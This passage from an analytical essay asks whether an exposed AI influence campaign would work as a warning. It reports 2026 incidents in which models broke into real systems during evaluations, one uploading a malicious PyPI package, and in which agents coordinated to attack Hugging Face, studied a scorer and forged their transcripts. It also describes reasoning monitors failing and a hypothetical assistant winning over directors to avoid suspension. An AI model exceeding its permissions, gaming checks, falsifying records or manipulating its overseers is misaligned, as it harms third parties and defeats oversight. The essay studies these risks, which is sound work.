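The mutiny argument is convincing for an all-out takeover, where an AI that fails loses everything and so has little reason to try early. It is less convincing for influence campaigns. If gaining power by persuasion takes years of building trust and winning permissions, as the first premise of the hopeful argument requires, the AI has to start while it is weak, and its first steps could go wrong. But those steps would also be small, and catching an assistant flattering a manager to get wider access would provide a weak warning at best.

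### Models that broke into real systems

The calculation about acting or waiting applies to an AI that weighs its chances carefully. In 2026 Anthropic was able to see how its models behaved when they did something seriously wrong.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. A further search found a fourth case. In each, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computers. It was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the test wrongly and left the connection live. These cases are separate from the attack on an open-source project during AISI's testing, for which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

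At first Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, acknowledging that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. It instead identified biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

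In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, during a run of 1,881 actions. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to get into a security company's live database. Anthropic later showed the evidence from this run, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 percent of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly said that it was acting on a real system for only about 1 percent of its actions.

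The researchers also replayed parts of the run with changes. Adding evidence that the internet was real, just before the model committed itself to the malicious package, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model went on to act outside its test environment in about 45 percent of replays with or without this evidence. A reminder to attack only the named targets stopped it in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when the reminder came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model carries on largely because it has already started.

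This looks nothing like an AI comparing the value of acting with the value of waiting. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. The behavior partly supports the hopeful argument, because it suggests that quite capable systems can act rashly before they can get away with it.

PyPI removed the package within an hour, but Anthropic took until August to find the fourth incident, which dated from January, even though the company already had the full record and the model had hidden nothing. The first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it.

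A model's biased reasoning can also mislead an overseer even when the model has no plan to do so. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's account led them to treat everything as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen did catch this behaviour reliably.

The lack of concealment is weak evidence about how a system with something to hide would behave, because a model told to break into a simulated network has no obvious reason to cover its tracks. Mythos 5 also showed a small hint of reticence. It acknowledged possible harm 27 percent of the time when told that its answer was a private note the operators would not read, compared with 13 percent otherwise.

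### Agents that had a reason to hide

OpenAI's agents behaved differently in July 2026, when they believed that someone would check their work. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident, which began with a hacking test called ExploitGym. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of the agents impossible tasks. It had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared software store. Over several days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

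The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not found the answer in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they extensively researched how to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had disguised one command as another in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. All the examples they saw were small, but investigators can count only the forgeries they recognise.

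So these agents responded to the prospect of a check by looking for ways around it, rather than giving up or waiting. In the reasoning that the investigators read, the agents were always trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but a person reviewing the incident would have relied on the same transcripts.

The episode also bears on two of the arguments about timing. Some agents acted as recruiters, persuading others to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. They looked for agents with little budget left and told one that it had no score left to lose. A system that expects to be replaced would reason the same way, although here the sacrifice was meant to help the group. The incident supports the claim that similar systems will cooperate readily, since more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. But they needed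 a channel to coordinate, and they left an enormous record. Copies that could coordinate without exchanging messages would be much harder to catch.

### What follows for influence campaigns

The agents in both companies' incidents were trying to pass tests, not to gain lasting influence over people. The recruiters did use a form of persuasion when they pressured other agents, but this lasted only days and was aimed at AI systems, not people. These cases make early, clumsy misconduct more plausible, but they don't show that it would take the form of a campaign.

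They also can't show how many systems are waiting. A model that considered misconduct and decided against it for now would have produced an ordinary transcript. Anthropic eventually widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, but the first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, so it would have missed an assistant that had been slanting its advice to executives.

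Researchers could test the calculation more directly by replaying a situation in which a model could gain influence and changing only what the model is told. If it tried more often when it expected to be replaced next week, and less often when it knew someone was reading its messages, that would be evidence that models weigh these things. One of Anthropic's replays came close to such a test. An internal research model had gone on to attack outside companies after its assigned target shut down. Anthropic replayed the episode from the point where the model discovered the shutdown, but told it that it could end the task without penalty if something in the environment had failed. The model quit within four turns every time.

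## Judging whether an exposed campaign would serve as a warning

If an AI started an influence campaign early, for its own ends, and investigators exposed it, the public might learn only that somebody had been running fake accounts. For the exposure to work as a warning about AI, people would have to recognise that no human had ordered the campaign and then change how they build or use AI systems.

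### What investigators would have to establish

Investigators would need to answer four questions, and the later ones are generally harder.

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | What could remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Do the accounts or messages belong together? | Shared servers, payments or devices; behaviour too similar to be chance | Who or what runs them |
| Did a model produce them? | A provider's logs containing the same drafts, or recovered agent software | Whether a person directed the model |
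| Which model was it? | The provider's account records, or model files on a seized computer | Who gave the model its instructions |
| Did any person order it? | The full instructions, notes and training history, plus replays in which the model starts a similar campaign unprompted | Whether somebody planted the aim during training |

Investigators already answer the first question fairly often. Anthropic could connect the 70 fake news sites because their operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks and hosted them behind a single deployment. The Record describes an Iranian network of about 300 accounts and pages that Meta found in late 2025, partly through its links to Iranian operations Meta already knew about. Links to earlier operations would be less useful against an AI acting for itself, which might have no earlier operations. If the AI had learnt its methods from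 published cases, the resemblance could even lead investigators to blame the wrong country.

The text alone is poor evidence that a model wrote it. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) cites a study in which AI-written election disinformation was indistinguishable from human journalism in more than half of the cases tested. A provider that finds the same text in its logs has much stronger evidence and knows which of its models wrote it. If the campaign used a downloaded model, investigators would probably need the computer it ran on or an admission like the one from IntelEye's co-founder.

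The last question requires investigators to prove a negative. AISI could answer it for Mythos 5 because AISI had written the agent's instructions, but Scott Shambaugh could not settle it for MJ Rathbun. The answer may also be partly yes. An owner might tell an agent to make a product popular without asking for a year of private messages undermining the product's safety reviewers. People who wanted to play down the incident could then blame careless instructions.

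### Why people would probably get the blame

Investigators have good reason to assume that a campaign has a human sponsor, because so far every exposed campaign lasting weeks or longer has had one. Suppose they expose 1,000 campaigns that used AI, including ten that AI systems ran without anyone ordering them. If investigators fail to identify the sponsors of 30 percent of the other 990, they will have 307 campaigns with no known sponsor, and only ten of those, about 3 percent, will be an AI's own project. An analyst who blamed an unidentified government or company for all 307 would be right about 97 percent of the time but would miss all ten that nobody ordered.

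Positive evidence could overcome this. Suppose a campaign meets a test if complete records show no order for it and replays reproduce it. If 80 percent of the AI systems' own campaigns met the test but only one in 1,000 human campaigns did, about eight AI campaigns and one human campaign would meet it. A campaign that met the test would therefore have roughly an 89 percent chance of being the AI's own. But investigators could apply the test only if they had the records and the model.

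The mistake would be more likely if an AI hired others to run its campaign. Anthropic could not confirm which customers had commissioned articles from LKM Company, the agency behind the 70 news sites. An AI with access to money could hire a similar agency by email. Investigators doing the same work would then correctly identify a commercial influence operation but never identify the AI as the client.

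Public records of AI incidents may not show this distinction either. In the register kept by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the entry *Meta Dismantles Iranian AI-Driven Influence Network Targeting US Citizens* (2026) classifies the network as an AI incident because the use of an AI system led directly to harm. That definition is reasonable, but a campaign that an AI ran for itself could appear in the same category with a similar description.

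### Who could notice and publish

Social media platforms are well placed to answer the first question and AI providers the second and third. Governments can intercept messages, seize computers and demand records. Outside researchers have less access, but they can publish findings that would embarrass a company or a government.

The US government sharply reduced its role in exposing foreign influence campaigns in 2025. In February the attorney general, Pam Bondi, disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. In April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation. In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated intelligence on such campaigns. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) notes that the government was pulling back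 from publicising influence campaigns just as AI was making them faster and harder to spot.

University teams lost capacity too. In 2024 Stanford wound down most of the work of its Internet Observatory, which had helped analyse the pro-Western network. The following spring the National Science Foundation cancelled many grants for research on misinformation. These cuts followed years of political attacks. *Written evidence submitted by Nina Jankowicz*, a submission to the UK Parliament, describes allegations that academic projects had passed posts to federal agencies, which then forced Twitter to remove them. Jankowicz, who runs a group that campaigns against disinformation, says the allegations were false.

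University researchers still made discoveries. In 2025, a team at Vanderbilt University published leaked internal documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that appeared to be using AI for influence operations in Hong Kong and Taiwan. But an AI working alone would have no staff to leak such documents.

AI providers, meanwhile, became much more active. OpenAI has published threat reports since early 2024. Anthropic published three in 2025 and another in September 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* calls the 2026 report Anthropic's most detailed account of misuse.

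People can therefore learn more easily which model a campaign used, but they depend more on companies to tell them. That dependence is a problem for the fourth question, because a provider would have to announce that its own product had been manipulating people. Providers sometimes publish embarrassing findings, as Anthropic did about its models' break-ins. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI also brought in the research groups METR and Redwood Research. But METR said its review would be brief, would answer only certain questions, and would not look for the root cause.

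Governments also have their own interest in influence campaigns. Biddle (2025) reports in *Pentagon Document* that the US military wanted machine-learning tools for propaganda campaigns overseas. An intelligence agency that found an unexplained campaign might suspect that its own side was secretly running it, and keep quiet.

### Whether people would respond

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares made the sceptical case in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. Soares had urged people in the effective altruism movement to treat the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. If governments could learn from a disaster that had killed millions, they should at least be able to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. By Soares's account, the effort achieved almost nothing. Yet the ban should have been easy, because only a handful of researchers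 wanted to do the research and governments often funded it. Restricting AI would mean opposing some of the world's strongest commercial interests over a danger that is harder to see.

The argument is strong against anyone who expects a shock to produce a global ban, but it is weaker as a general rule about governments. Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that Soares was relying on one example, and that a government can fail at one task while succeeding at a harder one. Others mentioned the destruction of most chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear ones. But one commenter recalled research concluding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them, and a great many people want AI.

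Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who work on AI safety, instead expected a warning shot to change what AI companies do, whether or not governments acted. That kind of response suits influence campaigns better, because a company can retrain an assistant or cut its permissions without waiting for a law.

Two informed people in the same discussion gave very different forecasts. Eli Lifland gave a 75 percent chance that a warning shot would happen, 50 percent that the AI safety community would have a good plan, 35 percent that it would have the influence to carry the plan out, and 5 percent that the plan would prevent a catastrophe that was otherwise coming. The product of these is 0.66 percent, or about 0.9 percent assuming a warning shot happens. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot had less than a 10 percent chance of happening. If one did, however, he gave an 80 percent chance that people would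 put more resources into safety and a 70 percent chance that this would be enough, for a combined chance of 56 percent.

The two figures are not quite comparable, since Lifland counted only cases in which disaster was the default. Even so, the forecasters disagreed much less about whether people would react than about whether the reaction would be enough. A reaction could also make things worse. One person warned in a reply that the US government might accept the danger in order to stay ahead of China.

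### What happened after the 2026 exposures

The agent-run campaigns that became public in September 2026 tested part of this, although people had ordered them. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) relied on US officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. So American intelligence agencies could still trace such campaigns after the cuts of 2025, but the public learned what the agencies knew from anonymous sources in a newspaper.

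The companies' immediate response was limited. According to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), Meta said it had found and removed most of the accounts linked to IntelEye, and the firm's co-founder conceded that it should have told the platforms about its experiment. Officials worried that newer systems would make such campaigns easier to launch and harder to detect. The first reports mention no hearing, sanction or new rule, though they appeared too soon to record a slower response.

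Officials had reacted more visibly to the hacking incidents of July. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that within weeks a congressional subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. These were steps to find out what had happened, not restrictions on AI, but they could produce the evidence needed to answer the fourth question.

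The difference may have several causes. The July incidents involved an American company that officials could question and a victim that could describe the damage, whereas the harm from an influence campaign is harder to demonstrate. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether such campaigns change public opinion at all. Reports of these campaigns also compete for attention with more frightening news. Anthropic's September report described nine influence operations, but the Associated Press's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) led its headline with biological weapons.

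An AI's own campaign would be more newsworthy than these if investigators could show that the AI was acting on its own. If they could not, the likely response would be to delete the accounts, as Meta did in September.

### Preparing before a warning arrives

If people respond badly to surprises, they could decide in advance what would count as a warning and what they would do about it. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a way to decide what counts as a warning, adapted from a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats. An "indicator" is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an "indication" is documented evidence that it has.

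They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, competently pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. There are five warning levels above a baseline of zero.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | No indications anywhere |
| 1 (low) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
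| 2 (medium) | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 (high) | Consistent patterns across real uses, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 (emergency) | Controls and corrective measures fail, with harm on a large scale |

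In the institute's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. The framework's creators also acknowledge that by Level 4 a system may already be in wide use and could act faster than people can respond.

The institute applied its scale in August 2026 and rated that summer's incidents Level 2 because the behaviour had moved from tests to real systems and the cases shared one indicator, acquiring resources without permission. But it also found deception and manipulation in the Mythos 5 attack on an open-source project, so that case had three indicators. By the published criteria, two in the same system can be enough for Level 3, and three is one of the signs of Level 4. Level 2 may still be sensible, since a student stopped the attack and AISI reported no evidence of harm. But someone else could reach a different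 level using the same table, which weakens a scale meant to settle such arguments in advance.

The framework would also fail to give warning if investigators wrongly blamed an AI's influence campaign on a government. The campaign would not be recorded as AI misbehaviour, so the warning level would stay the same.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) instead grades events by how many people they affect, how badly, and how hard the harm is to interrupt. The last measure suits covert persuasion better than a count of indicators does. An assistant that had won over four executives would have affected very few people, but its influence might be hard to undo if those executives controlled its permissions.

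Levels alone do not commit anyone to act. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* argues that emergency protocols are needed because the risk is increasingly plausible and remains unaddressed. For influence campaigns, the most useful commitments would protect the evidence. A provider could promise to keep the model and its logs after a suspicious incident, let outsiders replay the episode, and publish the result by a fixed date. Without such a promise, it would have to decide whether to do these things while its lawyers and investors were worrying about the result.

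### When the campaign has already reached its judges

Unlike a hacking attack, an influence campaign may change the minds of the people who have to respond to it. Suppose a company's nine directors must decide whether to suspend an AI assistant, and each would independently vote to do so with a probability of 60 percent. The chance of a majority for suspension is about 73 percent. If the assistant had already persuaded two directors to always vote to keep it, five of the other seven would have to vote for suspension, and the chance would fall to 42 percent. The assistant would then probably stay in use, even though it had won over only two of the nine directors.

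A public campaign could do similar damage by making people distrust everything. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, warns that audiences surrounded by AI-made content may stop believing any source. Many of them would then dismiss an announcement that an AI had been secretly manipulating people as more manipulation.

Asking a chatbot would not be a safe way to check a warning either. In October 2026 a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated falsehoods from the video. Nothing suggests that the tools did this on purpose. But if people asked a popular assistant whether a warning about it was true, a misaligned assistant could reassure them.

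This effect grows with time, so a late exposure is less useful as a warning than an early one, even if the evidence is equally good. If investigators catch a campaign in its second week, it has probably not yet changed the views of anyone who will judge it.

### Putting the steps together

A rough estimate shows how much each step matters. The numbers below are illustrative guesses, not measurements. For a single misaligned AI system, suppose that:

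- the chance that it tries an influence campaign early is 0.5
- if it tries, the chance that investigators expose it in time is 0.6
- if they expose it, the chance that they correctly attribute it to the AI's own aims is 0.4

The chance of a recognised exposure is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 12 percent. If people heed 40 percent of such exposures, the chance of a warning that changes anything is 4.8 percent.

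The exposure figure may be too high, because several recent campaigns stayed hidden for a year or more. The attribution figure could arise if investigators had a 90 percent chance of showing that a model was involved, then an 80 percent chance of identifying it, and then a 55 percent chance of ruling out a human order. The combined chance is about 40 percent, even though each step is more likely than not to succeed.

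If five independent systems each have a 12 percent chance of a recognised exposure, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.88⁵, or 47 percent. But systems trained on similar data by similar methods are not independent. If one waits, the others probably will too. The same investigators would also examine all five, so whatever stopped them attributing one campaign could stop them attributing the rest.

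| What the five systems have in common | Chance of at least one recognised exposure |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% |
| Whether they try early | 37% |
| Whether they try early, and whether investigators can attribute their campaigns | 20% |
| Everything | 12% |

In the third row, investigators are almost certain to expose at least one campaign if the systems attempt any. The result is still only 20 percent, because exposing more campaigns does not help if people cannot tell what they have found.

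The next table again covers a single system and shows how the 4.8 percent chance of a heeded warning changes when one factor is changed at a time.

| Factor | Starting value | Result if it rises by 0.2 | Result if it becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early attempt | 0.5 | 6.7% | 9.6% |
| Exposure in time | 0.6 | 6.4% | 8.0% |
| Correct attribution | 0.4 | 7.2% | 12% |
| Response | 0.4 | 7.2% | 12% |

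Attribution and response have the most room for improvement because they start lowest. I would prioritize attribution, since it also affects the response. People can easily dismiss a warning when experts are unsure whether an AI or a foreign government was responsible. If better evidence raised attribution to 0.6, and raised response to 0.5 by making people somewhat more willing to act, the chance of a heeded warning would nearly double, to 9 percent.

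The probability of an early attempt is the factor people know least about. If it were 0.1, the final figure would be about 1 percent, and if it were 0.8, the figure would be nearly 8 percent. Nobody should want to make AI systems more likely to try, but companies and governments can improve attribution now. The chance that attribution succeeds depends heavily on where the AI runs. If it were 70 percent for a hosted model whose provider opened its records and 10 percent for a downloaded model, the chance of a recognised exposure would be 21 percent and 3 percent respectively, with the other factors unchanged.
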